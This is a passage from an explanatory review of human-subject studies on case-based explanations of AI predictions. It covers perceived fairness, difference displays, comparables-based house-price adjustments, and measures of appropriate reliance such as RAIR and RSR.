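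The explanation may not be at fault if Colm's record makes the landlord think less of the system. He has learned that the system has to separate two very similar men and could easily get one of them wrong. Cai and colleagues showed that examples can change how capable a system seems, but a higher opinion is an improvement only if the system's performance justifies it.

### When the decision is about a person

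In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked whether explanations make automated decisions seem just. Participants read about fictional people whom a computer had treated badly, for example by refusing them a loan or a promotion, denying them the cheapest car insurance or freezing their bank accounts. They did not use a system themselves.

They compared four styles of explanation. The table adapts each one to the pub example, with invented figures, and words it as the system's explanation to the customer who has lost his keys.

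| Style | What it contains | In the pub |
|---|---|---|
| Input influence | How strongly each feature counted for or against the outcome | Alcohol +++, snack +, long stay − |
| Sensitivity | How much a feature would have to change to reverse the outcome | With 9 units instead of 14, the prediction would have been "under" |
| Case-based | The most similar past case | A man of the same weight drank 14 units and failed his breath test |
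| Demographic | Outcomes for people in the same broad categories | 55% of male customers were over the limit |

In one online experiment, 325 people each judged 12 decisions. One group saw no explanations, and each of the other four saw a single style throughout. The style made little difference. It significantly affected only how appropriate people thought the factors were and, for loans, how fair they thought the process was.

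In another experiment, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same loan or insurance decision, as if from four different companies. This time, style affected how people rated the process and the factors in both settings, and whether they thought the outcome was deserved in the loan setting. Case-based explanations scored consistently lower than sensitivity explanations and occasionally lower than the others. The effects were modest, as the published test statistics imply that style accounted for roughly 4 to 8% of the variation in these ratings. Binns and colleagues suggest that people stop noticing a style they see repeatedly, whereas direct comparison makes the differences easier to notice.

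The reported tests also appear to compare the four styles only with one another. If so, they do not show that a past case makes a decision seem less just than giving no explanation. Perceived justice is also different from trust. One interviewee called a decision unfair but understandable from the company's point of view, and a person with that view may still expect the company's predictions to be accurate.

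The explanations in that study were written by hand. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) generated the same four styles from a working model, which predicted whether defendants in Florida would reoffend and was about 67% accurate. In September 2018 they recruited 160 online workers. Each worker saw one style, judged six defendants and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly.

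Case-based explanations seemed less fair to participants than input-influence explanations (p = 0.06) and demographic ones (p = 0.08), but both results narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05. The differences also appeared only after Dodge and colleagues adjusted for participants' existing opinions about machine learning and about using race as a factor. Opinions about machine learning affected the ratings much more clearly than the style of explanation did. Dodge and colleagues take this result as evidence that people generally see case-based explanations as less fair, but it is weak evidence for so broad a claim. The study also had no comparison group without explanations.

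The choice of defendants may also have lowered the ratings of case explanations. To test whether people could detect racial bias, Dodge and colleagues looked for defendants whose prediction would change if their race did. They found 23 among roughly 1,000, all close to the borderline between the two predictions, and drew two of each participant's six defendants from this group. Near the borderline, similar people tend to have mixed outcomes, so past cases offer little support for either prediction. Participants who rated these explanations poorly may have noticed that the evidence was weak.

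This reading has some support. Fairness ratings differed more between biased predictions and the others with case-based explanations than with input-influence ones, though this result was again only marginally significant (p = 0.07). If the explanations are meant to help people notice doubtful predictions, a low fairness rating may be a sign of success.

### Is one earlier person an arbitrary reason?

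The fairness ratings may be low because it seems arbitrary to judge one person by what another did. Binns and colleagues heard this objection when they interviewed 19 people in 2018. In one example, the system had compared a candidate called Jing with an employee called Joel, and a participant pointed out that Joel might have performed badly for reasons that had nothing to do with Jing. Another thought that a lender should look at a woman's own ability to repay, not at the characteristics of other people who couldn't.

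Participants in Dodge and colleagues' study complained about case-based explanations even when these drew on more than one case. The program often found several past defendants whose recorded features were identical to the current one's, and reported what percentage of them had the predicted outcome. It showed a single person only when there was no exact match. One participant thought it unfair to compare a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. Binns and colleagues' sample text for the case-based style, addressed to a driver, also stated that the decision was based on thousands of similar cases before describing one of them.

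The interviewee whose remark gave Binns and colleagues their title disliked a system that ignored a man's abilities and told him he had a 20% chance of success. The remark was about a percentage, not a similar case, so part of the objection is to any prediction about a person based on what other people did. Almost every statistical model does this, but a case-based explanation that names Joel makes it obvious.

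The precedent could also have been better. In the insurance example, a driver called Sarah is compared with Claire, a past customer who had an accident the following year. But Claire drove 850 miles a month to Sarah's 800, and did 25% of her driving at night to Sarah's 20%. Claire was riskier on both counts, so Sarah could fairly reply that Claire's accident proves little about her. An a fortiori case would have used a more cautious driver than Sarah who still had an accident. Participants might have found that harder to dismiss, but Binns and colleagues did not try it.

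Sensitivity explanations also showed people what they could have done differently, such as asking for a smaller loan, and one interviewee praised this as the right way to turn somebody down. Sarah learns nothing she can act on from Claire's accident. The case-based style lost most consistently to the sensitivity style, and its lack of practical advice may partly explain the gap.

Not everyone objects to comparisons between people. One of Dodge and colleagues' participants thought it fair to "compare the actions of people with similar history and backgrounds", though another doubted whether any two people would still be identical if the software considered more about them. Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 lay people about mock-ups of explanations for decisions in health, safety, finance and education. They concluded that similar examples are easy to understand and that people naturally use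 them to check a decision by analogy. Their main criticism was that the examples did not highlight the features that users needed to compare side by side. These interviews did not measure whether similar cases raise trust.

The subject of the prediction probably matters too. Alcohol affects similar bodies in broadly similar ways, so Aidan's breath test seems relevant to another man of his weight. Joel's performance after a promotion depended on his effort, his colleagues and his luck, and Jing may share none of these. That would explain why cases were rated well in the 2003 pub study and poorly in the fairness studies. But other differences between the studies could also explain the contrast. The 2003 participants compared cases with rules and judged how convincing they were, while the later participants judged fairness, often towards people who had just received bad news.

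A better test would show participants the same decision with a single precedent, with the outcomes of twenty similar people, or with no explanation, and then measure both perceived fairness and trust. None of these studies did this.

### The argument for abandoning case-based explanations

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, went further than he and his colleagues had in 2019, arguing that designers should avoid case-based explanations unless the system actually decides by looking up nearest neighbours or in some similar way. That exception is narrow. A 2021 survey he cites on the methods data scientists use had no separate category for nearest neighbours, so they could account for at most the 3.3% of answers under "other".

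Dodge's first reason is that users seem to dislike these explanations. He relies on the two fairness studies and on a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which examples tended to persuade people to follow even incorrect advice. Misleading users is a serious problem, but it is little evidence that they dislike the explanations. Dodge does not take into account the 2003 result, which favoured cases, and the fairness studies are too weak to establish a general dislike.

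His objection to similarity scores is stronger. The same distance between two cases can matter a great deal near a borderline, as with the payments either side of $10,000, and make no difference far from it. Missing information makes this worse. A chess program's record of a position contains everything that matters about it, so similar records usually describe similar positions. The pub's records don't show whether a man drank his last three units in the final ten minutes, so two customers who look almost identical on the screen may be in quite different states.

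Dodge also argues that a few examples are too little evidence for a confident claim, and that they sometimes contradict it. In 16% of the test cases in the 2019 study, most of the people with identical features had the opposite outcome to the one predicted. For example, the software might predict that a man will reoffend and then report that most people with the same features did not.

Whether this kind of disagreement is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. It embarrasses a company that wants to justify its decisions, but it may be the most useful information on the screen for a judge who has to decide how much weight to give the prediction. The fraud analysts' tool relied on it.

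His last reason is a practical one, that the designer must still have the training data and be free to show it. Removing names may not be enough to protect people's privacy. In a village pub, a customer who reads about a 95-kilogram man who stayed for four hours and ate a full meal may well know who failed the breath test.

After Dodge's paper, Gates and colleagues ran another pub study in 2023, asking people to rate explanations of predictions about drinkers. People again responded well to past cases. This weakens the claim that users dislike cases in general, but it doesn't show how people would react to them in the decisions that worried Dodge, such as those about defendants and insurance customers.

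## Does it help to point out how the past case differs?

Listing the differences has little measurable effect on how people rate an explanation, at least when the cases are simple enough to compare by eye. Putting a value on each difference can help people make better estimates, but the evidence comes from a single 2026 paper, in which only one of two ways of calculating the values worked.

A difference display is a table, text or highlight that shows where the past case and the current case differ. For Aidan, the nearest neighbour in the earlier example, the display would have one entry, length of stay (90 minutes against 240), because he matches tonight's customer on everything else. The landlord could find that difference without the display by comparing two short columns. Differences would be harder to find between two hospital patients with thirty test results each.

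### Four displays for the same drinkers

The 2023 pub study by Gates and colleagues directly tested displays that show how a past case differs from the current one. They recruited 110 people through flyers, mailing lists and word of mouth, paid them $8 each and analysed data from the 89 who completed all 12 trials correctly. About 90% had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 37% said they could write AI code, so the sample did not represent typical landlords.

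In each trial, the participant entered the facts about one pub visitor and received a prediction of "over" or "under" with an explanation. Everyone saw the same 12 visitors. The predictions for about half of them were wrong, and nobody pointed this out. Each participant saw four displays, three times each.

| Display | What it contains | In the pub example |
|---|---|---|
| Case alone | The nearest neighbour and his outcome | Aidan's record and his failed test |
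| Difference table | The same, with a short table of similarities and differences | Aidan's record, with a row for 90 minutes against 240 |
| Difference text | The same information in sentences | A sentence stating that Aidan stayed for less time |
| Unlike neighbour added | The nearest neighbour and the nearest unlike neighbour | Aidan, who failed his test, and Colm, who passed |

After each trial, participants rated convincingness and trust, as described earlier, and whether the explanation gave good information for assessing how the system made decisions.

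The type of display affected all three ratings. In the table below, F is the ratio of the variation between displays to the variation expected by chance, so a larger F is stronger evidence of a real difference.

| Question | F | p | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good information | 6.94 | below 0.001 | 7.1% |
| Convincing | 5.02 | 0.002 | 5.5% |
| Trust in future decisions | 4.75 | 0.004 | 5.2% |

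These tests show only that some of the displays differed, so Gates and colleagues compared them in pairs to find out which. Every significant difference involved the display with the unlike neighbour, which always scored lower. The next table shows how many points higher each of the other displays scored on the five-point scale. The gaps are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

| Lead over the display with the unlike neighbour | Good information | Convincing | Trust |
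|---|---|---|---|
| Case alone | Not significant | 0.30 (p = 0.026) | 0.26 (p = 0.032) |
| Difference table | 0.40 (p = 0.002) | 0.37 (p = 0.004) | 0.32 (p = 0.004) |
| Difference text | 0.37 (p = 0.002) | Not significant | 0.25 (p = 0.018) |

When Gates and colleagues controlled for wrong predictions and for how similar the past case was, the two missing differences became significant as well.

They conclude that a table of similarities and differences is helpful on all three measures. Their tests do not support this if "helpful" means better than the case alone, because the case alone, the table and the text did not differ significantly from one another on any measure. The table beat the unlike neighbour on three measures, while the case alone did so on only two, but the gaps above put the table only about 0.07 of a point ahead of the case alone on convincingness and 0.05 ahead on trust.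 The text was about 0.01 behind the case alone on trust.

Gates and colleagues suggest a better explanation elsewhere in the paper, which is that people were comfortable judging the similarities for themselves. The visitor had only five details, and participants had just typed them in. Gates and colleagues still expect people to benefit from help with comparison in more complicated subjects. They cite a 2004 study of tablet-formulation software in which users preferred a visual display of similarity to text, but that study had only two users.

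### Why would a second case lower the ratings?

Gates and colleagues had predicted that the unlike neighbour would raise ratings because users would see where the precedent stops applying. In an earlier test by Doyle and colleagues, it had at least helped people who thought the advice was wrong.

A lower rating may be reasonable, because Colm's pass counts against the advice to keep the keys. With only two possible outcomes, the unlike neighbour has the right one whenever the advice is wrong, as it was in about half the trials. A designer who removed the unlike neighbour because people rated it poorly might be removing the best evidence against bad advice.

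Workload is another possible reason. The display showed two past cases without marking how either differed from the current one, so participants had three records to compare. Colm's case might have been more useful with a table showing that he drank five fewer units than tonight's customer and ate a full meal, but none of the four displays paired his case with such a table.

Average ratings for all four displays were between about 3.4 and 4.2, so even the lowest was above the scale's midpoint of 3. When Gates and colleagues compared each person's average ratings, roughly half of participants rated the difference table higher than the unlike neighbour, about a quarter rated the unlike neighbour higher, and the rest rated them equally.

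### Does it matter how the system finds the case?

A difference display helps the user compare two records, but it does not explain why the system chose that past case. Gates and colleagues tested whether showing users more of the search would help. Twenty-six participants entered all five facts on a form before the system looked for a match. The other 63 answered questions one at a time. For 30 of them, the program ordered the questions to narrow down the records quickly and stopped when one best match remained. For the other 33, it began with alcohol and food, the two most predictive facts, and then asked about gender, frame size and length of stay.

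The retrieval method had no detectable effect on any of the three ratings. Gates and colleagues find this encouraging for systems whose similarity measure is hard to explain, such as twin systems, because users seem to care about the case rather than how the program found it.

That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The groups were small, and users can't learn how a similarity measure works from the order in which they answer questions. A landlord who answers a question about alcohol before one about food still doesn't know whether alcohol counts twice as much as food or the same amount. The study did not test whether he would think less of Aidan's case if he knew the weights.

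The similarity of the past case to the current one did seem to affect convincingness (F = 9.59, p = 0.002) and trust (F = 8.22, p = 0.004). Gates and colleagues thought less similar cases probably lowered both, but did not claim to have established the direction of the effect.

### Marking what matches in a photograph

Photographs are harder to compare than pub records because they don't come with a list of features. If a network labels a picture and retrieves a similar one, the viewer can't tell which parts of the two pictures the network matched. Highlighting can show these parts, but it marks similarities rather than differences.

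*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) presents a way to mark matching parts of the current picture and a past one after a network has made its prediction. The program finds the part of the current picture that contributed most to the label. It then searches the 50 nearest neighbours for the most similar part, ignoring parts that mattered little to the network, and draws a box around each of the two matching parts.

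They tested the boxes on 163 people. Each person saw 24 photographs that a network had labelled wrongly and 8 that it had labelled correctly, which served as attention checks. The mislabelled photographs were split into two sets of 12, and one group saw boxes only on set B while the other saw them only on set A. Everyone rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that each label was correct.

People gave the boxed pictures in set B an average rating of 1.93 and those in set A an average of 1.77 (p = 0.03). Kenny and colleagues read this as evidence that highlighting affects how people see certain errors. But both averages come from boxed pictures, so the test compares two sets of photographs, not boxed pictures with unboxed ones. Kenny and colleagues note that people generally rated set B as more correct.

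Kenny and colleagues made the more relevant comparison in an analysis they added after seeing the results. Four of the twelve errors in set B were ambiguous, meaning that people did not clearly reject the label. One was a pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". The average rating for these four pictures was 3.04 with boxes and 2.83 without. Kenny and colleagues report p = 0.036 from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The two-tailed test they used for their main comparison would give about 0.07. The result is suggestive at best, also because it rests on only four pictures, which they selected using the same ratings.

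Kenny and colleagues describe the effect as calibrating people's sense of correctness. That is a fair description for the pie, because the box shows that the network was responding to a real lemon, which makes the label less foolish than it first seems. The same effect would be harmful if a box made a plainly wrong label more believable, a risk they acknowledge. The experiment used correct labels only as attention checks, so it could not show whether boxes help people tell right labels from wrong ones. It also did not measure trust or reliance.

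Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) reported a more favourable result a year earlier in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*. About 700 people had to decide whether to accept or reject a system's labels for everyday objects or birds. Some saw up to five nearest neighbours with five matching patches marked in each. Nguyen and colleagues report that these marked examples helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than any other explanation they tested, including ordinary nearest neighbours.

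Their system used the matching patches to choose its neighbours and its label, so the marks showed part of how it reached its decision. This also meant that people who saw marked patches did not always see the same past cases as people who saw ordinary nearest neighbours. Some of the benefit may have come from better neighbours rather than the marks.

### Putting a value on each difference

Estate agents have long valued houses by finding similar ones that have sold, called comparables, and adjusting each sale price for how that house differs from the one being valued. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, adapts this practice to explain a model's predictions.

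The simplest version makes no adjustments. It averages the sale prices of the past houses and gives more weight to the more similar ones:

estimate = (ρ₁y₁ + ρ₂y₂ + … + ρₙyₙ) ÷ (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₙ)

Here y₁ is the sale price of one past house, ρ₁ is its similarity to the current house and n is the number of past houses. If every past house is larger than the current one, this average will probably be too high.

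Linear adjustments are meant to correct for that. For each past house, the program fits a linear formula to the model's predictions for altered copies of the house, much as Nugent and Cunningham's program did for drinkers. The formula gives a rate for each feature, such as dollars per square foot. The program multiplies each rate by the difference in that feature and adds the results to the sale price.

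A rate that holds for houses similar to the past one may not hold for the current one. An extra 200 square feet might add a lot to the price of a cramped house but much less to the price of a mansion. If the two houses are very different, using a single rate can produce a badly wrong adjustment.

Traced adjustments address this by moving from the past house to the current one in small steps. At each step, the program changes a feature to match the current house and estimates how the model's prediction would change. The path is made of straight segments. Each feature has a fixed rate within a segment, but the rates can change between segments, which lets the path bend with the model's predictions.

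Many paths lead from one house to another, so Zhang and colleagues had the program look for one that is both accurate and readable. It minimises a total penalty:

L = λ₁F + λ₂S + λ₃D + λ₄M + λ₅E

F is the gap between the path and the model's predictions. S penalises changing many features in one step, D penalises changing the same feature more than once, M penalises reversals of direction, and E penalises steps of very unequal size. Each λ sets the weight of its penalty.

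Of the five penalties, only F concerns faithfulness to the model. The other four make the path easier to follow, but increasing any of them made the explanation less faithful in tests on house prices. So even a traced adjustment is a compromise between faithfulness and readability.

### A house worth $620,200 or $504,600

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a small, 106-year-old house of 910 square feet, 2.34 miles from the city centre. The program compares it with two past sales.

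| | Current house | Past house sold for $600,000 | Adjustment | Past house sold for $710,000 | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1½ | 1½ | 0 | 1 | +$3,100 |
| Living area (sq ft) | 910 | 1,180 | −$76,800 | 1,400 | −$98,700 |
| Condition | 4 | 3 | +$2,800 | 4 | 0 |
| Building quality | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Miles to the centre | 2.34 | 2.39 | +$44,800 | 2.45 | +$47,900 |
| Age in years | 106 | 106 | 0 | 106 | 0 |
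| Adjusted price | | $570,700 | | $662,300 | |
| Weight in the estimate | | 46% | | 54% | |
| Model's prediction | $504,600 | $554,400 | | $630,000 | |

The program adjusts the price of the $600,000 house in three steps. It first reduces the size from 1,180 to 910 square feet, which subtracts $76,800. It then improves the condition from 3 to 4, which adds $2,800, and finally moves the house from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from the centre, which adds $44,800. After rounding, the adjusted price is $570,700.

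The same procedure brings the $710,000 house down to $662,300. The program then combines the two:

0.46 × $570,700 + 0.54 × $662,300 = $620,200

Without adjustments, the same weights would have given $659,400.

The model predicts $504,600 for the current house, which is $115,600 lower. Most of the gap arises because the program adds the model's adjustments to actual sale prices, and the model had underestimated both of those prices. It predicted $554,400 for the house that sold for $600,000 and $630,000 for the one that sold for $710,000. With the weights above, these two errors account for about $64,000 of the gap.

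The remaining $51,000 or so comes from the adjustments. According to the model, the current house is worth $49,800 less than the $600,000 house and $125,400 less than the $710,000 one. The adjustments also lowered the prices, but only by $29,300 and $47,700.

The $620,200 figure is therefore a second estimate, based partly on the market and partly on the model, rather than an explanation of $504,600. It could well be the better estimate, because it starts from prices that people paid. The model was wrong by $107,800 on average on this kind of data, so a gap of $115,600 between the two estimates is not remarkable.

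The display gives an attentive user a way to choose between the two figures. It shows that the model's estimates were too low for both past houses, which suggests that its estimate for this one may also be too low. One student who tried the tool reasoned this way and raised his estimates. Another pointed out that this reasoning fails when the model's estimates are too high for some past cases and too low for others.

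### Did the adjustments improve people's estimates?

Zhang and colleagues first tested the estimates without users, on data about houses, salaries, energy use, cancer drugs and crops. On house prices, traced adjustments came closest to both the true values and the model's predictions, followed by linear adjustments. Results on the other data were broadly similar.

They then recruited 330 people online to estimate house prices or salaries. Each person used one of four displays: past cases alone, past cases with a regression formula fitted through them, linear adjustments, or traced adjustments. The number of past cases varied from one to four. For every house or employee, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value, and Zhang and colleagues took its midpoint as the estimate.

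Only traced adjustments improved the estimates. People who saw them made smaller errors than people who used the other three displays (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008). Linear adjustments, which also put a plausible dollar figure beside each difference, did no better than past cases alone. So the figures helped only when they followed the model's predictions more closely.

The number of past cases also affected people's error, which fell from one case to two (p < 0.0001), did not change reliably from two to three, and rose from three to four (p = 0.0014). In the tests without users, the calculated house-price estimates generally improved as the number of past cases increased to eight, so the rise at four was probably due to the people rather than the calculations. Four past houses with six adjustments each gave people 24 figures to read, plus any intermediate steps they opened.

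Zhang and colleagues conclude that traced adjustments improve people's understanding of the model, but participants could have made better estimates without understanding it better. All four displays included a combined estimate like the $620,200 above, and the one based on traced adjustments was the most accurate, so a participant could have done well by copying it and ignoring the rest of the table.

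Comments from an earlier study with 25 students suggest that some people used the tool in roughly this way. One student said they checked that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed the combined price. Another was convinced after a few practice cases and later felt too lazy to open the detailed steps. Several found those steps overwhelming. To distinguish understanding from copying, an experiment would have to include some badly wrong adjustments and record whether people noticed them.

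### Did people find the adjustments more helpful?

The participants who made better estimates did not clearly rate their display more highly. In their summary of results, Zhang and colleagues list traced adjustments as making the past cases seem more helpful than the other displays did. But the test gave p = 0.041, well above the threshold of 0.005 they had set because they were making up to ten comparisons, and their discussion of the ratings reports no significant differences. Ratings of ease of use did not clearly differ between the displays either.

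The 330 participants rated how helpful and easy to use the parts of the display were, and how confident they were in their own estimates. They did not fill in a trust questionnaire. Some of the 25 students said in interviews that they trusted the adjusted prices more, but a few remarks can't show that adjustments raise trust in general.

People who saw traced adjustments made better estimates, but their helpfulness ratings were similar to those of people who saw the other displays, so ratings alone would have missed the main benefit. Gates and colleagues had only ratings, so a difference table might have helped their participants make better decisions without making the explanation seem better. The 2026 study doesn't settle this because all its displays set the cases' features side by side. It also couldn't test the 2023 result for unlike neighbours, since no display included one.

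### Prices for houses that nobody sold

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five property professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. They liked explanations given as comparables and adjustments because they already work that way. One said that changing one feature per step matched the profession's practice.

But one valuer objected that the intermediate houses are invented and have no market price, so basing the next adjustment on them could add to the uncertainty. In the example, the path passes through a house of 910 square feet in condition 3, 2.39 miles from the centre, with a price of $523,200, although no such house was sold.

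This objection concerns the main appeal of a precedent, which is that it really happened. A buyer paid the $600,000, but every later figure in the column depends on the model. Because the display puts them all in the same table, users could give the model's figures some of the trust they give the sale price.

This argument is weaker against adjustments in general. Valuers also invent a house when they correct a sale price for a missing bathroom, and their figures are not always well founded. One of the five valuers admitted using adjustment rules without deriving them, and another said that companies calculate adjustments differently. A traced path at least shows each step. Another valuer welcomed the invented houses as extra points of reference, because real comparables are often hard to find.

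The professionals agreed that the display should clearly label the intermediate houses as hypothetical. One also regarded a very large adjustment as a sign that the houses were too different to compare. Valuers can use this helpful check without knowing how the model works. For example, an adjustment of $98,700 for living area might prompt a valuer to look for a smaller house instead.

### Knowing a difference and knowing what it is worth

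A list of differences gives the user facts to check. If the screen shows that Aidan stayed for 90 minutes and tonight's customer for 240, the landlord can confirm both figures from the records. He still has to decide whether the longer stay makes the customer more or less likely to be over the limit, and by how much. The list saves him a little time if he already knows, but if he wrongly believes that a longer stay means a higher reading, it draws his attention to the difference without correcting him.

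An adjustment supplies the missing judgement. Suppose Aidan's record included a reading of 120 against a limit of 80, and the system estimated that another 150 minutes would have lowered it by 45. His adjusted reading would be 75, and the best precedent for "over" would become evidence for "under". With an adjustment of 35 instead, he would still be over. The landlord's decision now depends on a number that he can't look up in any record. (These figures are invented. For a system that predicts only "over" or "under", Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the probability of each outcome.)

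The two kinds of help can also fail in different ways, as the house example shows. A buyer who read a plain list of differences would probably skip the distances of 2.39 and 2.34 miles, which are only about 80 metres apart. Yet the program values that difference at $44,800, more than half of what it takes off for the loss of 270 square feet. The 80 metres may stand for a better neighbourhood, which the table doesn't include, or the model may have learned something false about distance. The adjustment lets the buyer see the high value placed on distance, which the list would not, but a buyer who simply accepts the total will pay for the 80 metres without checking whether that value makes sense.

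## Do similar cases help people tell good advice from bad?

Similar cases can help people reject bad advice if they show that the system has misjudged cases like the current one, but cases that merely resemble the current one can make bad advice more persuasive. The most detailed evidence comes from two experiments, published in 2023 and 2024, whose results seem at first to conflict. Experiments from 2026 measured the same kind of decision, but mostly with other kinds of explanation.

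### How researchers measure reliance

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which the user's final answer matches the advice. The switch fraction is the share in which the user changes their first answer after seeing the advice. Neither depends on whether the advice was right, so they can't show whether people relied on it appropriately.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two rates that measure how well people tell good advice from bad. The user answers alone, sees the advice and then answers again.

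relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to follow right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

RAIR is the rate of rightly switching to the system's advice, and RSR is the rate of rightly keeping one's own answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Both exclude cases where the person's first answer matched the advice, because the agreement may be a coincidence.

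Suppose the landlord judges 20 customers, and the system is right about 14 of them. The table compares his final answers with and without a nearest neighbour shown alongside the advice. The figures are invented.

| His first answer | System's advice | Customers | Final answers right, advice alone | Final answers right, with neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 | 3 |
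| Right | Wrong | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Advice alone | With neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 13 ÷ 20 = 65% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Switch fraction | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% | 7 ÷ 20 = 35% |
| RAIR | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% | 3 ÷ 6 = 50% |
| RSR | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |

Seeing the neighbouring cases makes the landlord switch to the system's advice three more times, and the advice is wrong each time. He accepts right advice no more often than before, so he misjudges three more customers. A designer who looked only at agreement would see that the landlord had become more willing to use the system, but would miss the extra errors.

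The same counts show whether the landlord is worth consulting at all. If he followed the system every time, he would be right about 14 customers. He gains one each time he keeps a right answer against wrong advice, and loses one each time he rejects right advice. With advice alone, he gets 14 + 4 − 3 = 15 right. With the neighbours, he gets 14 + 1 − 3 = 12, fewer than the system's 14 or the 13 he got right by himself.

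Schemmer and colleagues measured both rates in a 2023 experiment in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some saw only the system's advice, and others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Highlighting raised RAIR from 30% to 39% (p = 0.05) and left RSR roughly the same, at 72% without highlighting and 69% with it. Highlighting did not affect trust, but people who trusted the system more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they were more likely to accept both right and wrong advice.

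A combined score can hide this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to a system's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

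### Two experiments that seem to disagree

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions. Half judged whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the system's advice, which was correct for ten of them.

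For eight of the cases, the advice came with feature weights, which show how much each fact or word counted towards the prediction. For the other eight, it came with the two nearest neighbours from the system's training data. The screen showed each neighbour's true outcome and the system's prediction for it, so participants could see whether the system had been right about that neighbour.

| Average accuracy | No advice | Advice with feature weights | Advice with two neighbours |
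|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

When people saw neighbours, they were more accurate than they had been alone and more accurate than the system, which was right 62.5% of the time. They could not have done this by always copying the neighbour's true outcome, which would have scored about 63% on incomes and 60% on professions.

Chen and colleagues also break the results down by whether the first answer and the advice were right, which gives the two rates directly.

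| | Income, feature weights | Income, neighbours | Profession, feature weights | Profession, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 70.6% | 66.7% | 72.2% | 58.3% |
| RSR | 42.9% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 75.0% |

People who saw neighbours were better at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting right advice. They also did better when both their first answer and the advice were wrong, cases that the two rates exclude. In these cases, participants reached the right answer in 10 of 40 decisions with neighbours, compared with 3 of 47 with feature weights.

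Chen and colleagues themselves advise caution about these figures. The improvement over no advice was significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not for incomes (p = 0.07). The participants were not typical lay people, since 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made them study the neighbours more carefully than they would at work. Most importantly, nobody saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment shows that neighbours worked better than feature weights but not whether they worked better than no explanation.

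*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared four ways of presenting a system's suggestion. The 274 participants named the species in 12 photographs of birds, using a reference picture of each species. They then saw the system's suggestion, which was right seven times out of 12, and could change their answer. One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, a third saw the photograph with the influential pixels highlighted, and a fourth saw the neighbours with highlighting.

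| | RAIR | RSR | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 41.1% | 88.8% | 7.2 points |
| Highlighted photograph | 33.1% | 83.7% | 4.1 points |
| Two neighbours | 49.0% | 79.3% | 7.3 points |
| Two neighbours with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 5.5 points |

People who saw neighbours accepted more right advice than people who saw the advice alone, but also more wrong advice, so the two groups gained almost exactly the same amount of accuracy. Casolin and colleagues found no benefit from any of the explanations over advice alone, and they associate showing neighbours with greater reliance on wrong advice.

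The evidence that neighbours alone do harm is borderline. If the four groups were about the same size, the 9.5-point gap in RSR is about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence when several groups are being compared. The 16-point drop for neighbours with highlighting is harder to explain by chance. Each person's rates are also based on very few decisions. With 12 birds and first answers right nearly 60% of the time, a typical participant would have had only about three chances to keep a right answer against wrong advice.

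Casolin and colleagues calculated a rate for each person and then averaged the rates, whereas Schemmer and colleagues pooled everybody's decisions, which can give a different result. Suppose the landlord starts with one wrong answer and ignores the right advice, while the landlady starts with two and accepts the right advice both times. Pooling gives a RAIR of two thirds, because she contributes two of the three decisions. Averaging their personal rates of 0 and 1 gives one half. A drawback of averaging is that somebody who never faced the relevant situation has no rate. Casolin and colleagues gave such people 50%.

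In a second task, participants had to predict what the system would suggest for four new photographs, and the neighbours seemed to help. A person can therefore get better at predicting the system's suggestions while getting worse at noticing when they are wrong.

### How a neighbour exposes an error

Of the many differences between the two experiments, the most important may be that Chen and colleagues showed whether the system had been right about each neighbour. Casolin and colleagues left out both the true species and the predicted one, to make a fair comparison with the highlighted photographs, which included neither.

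Chen and colleagues identified three ways people came to override advice, based on what their participants said. Some already had a strong opinion. One participant, for example, knew that lorry drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction that the driver in question did not. Others used what they knew about the features to find fault with the explanation. Some noticed a sign that the system was unreliable for this kind of case, most often that it had been wrong about the neighbours.

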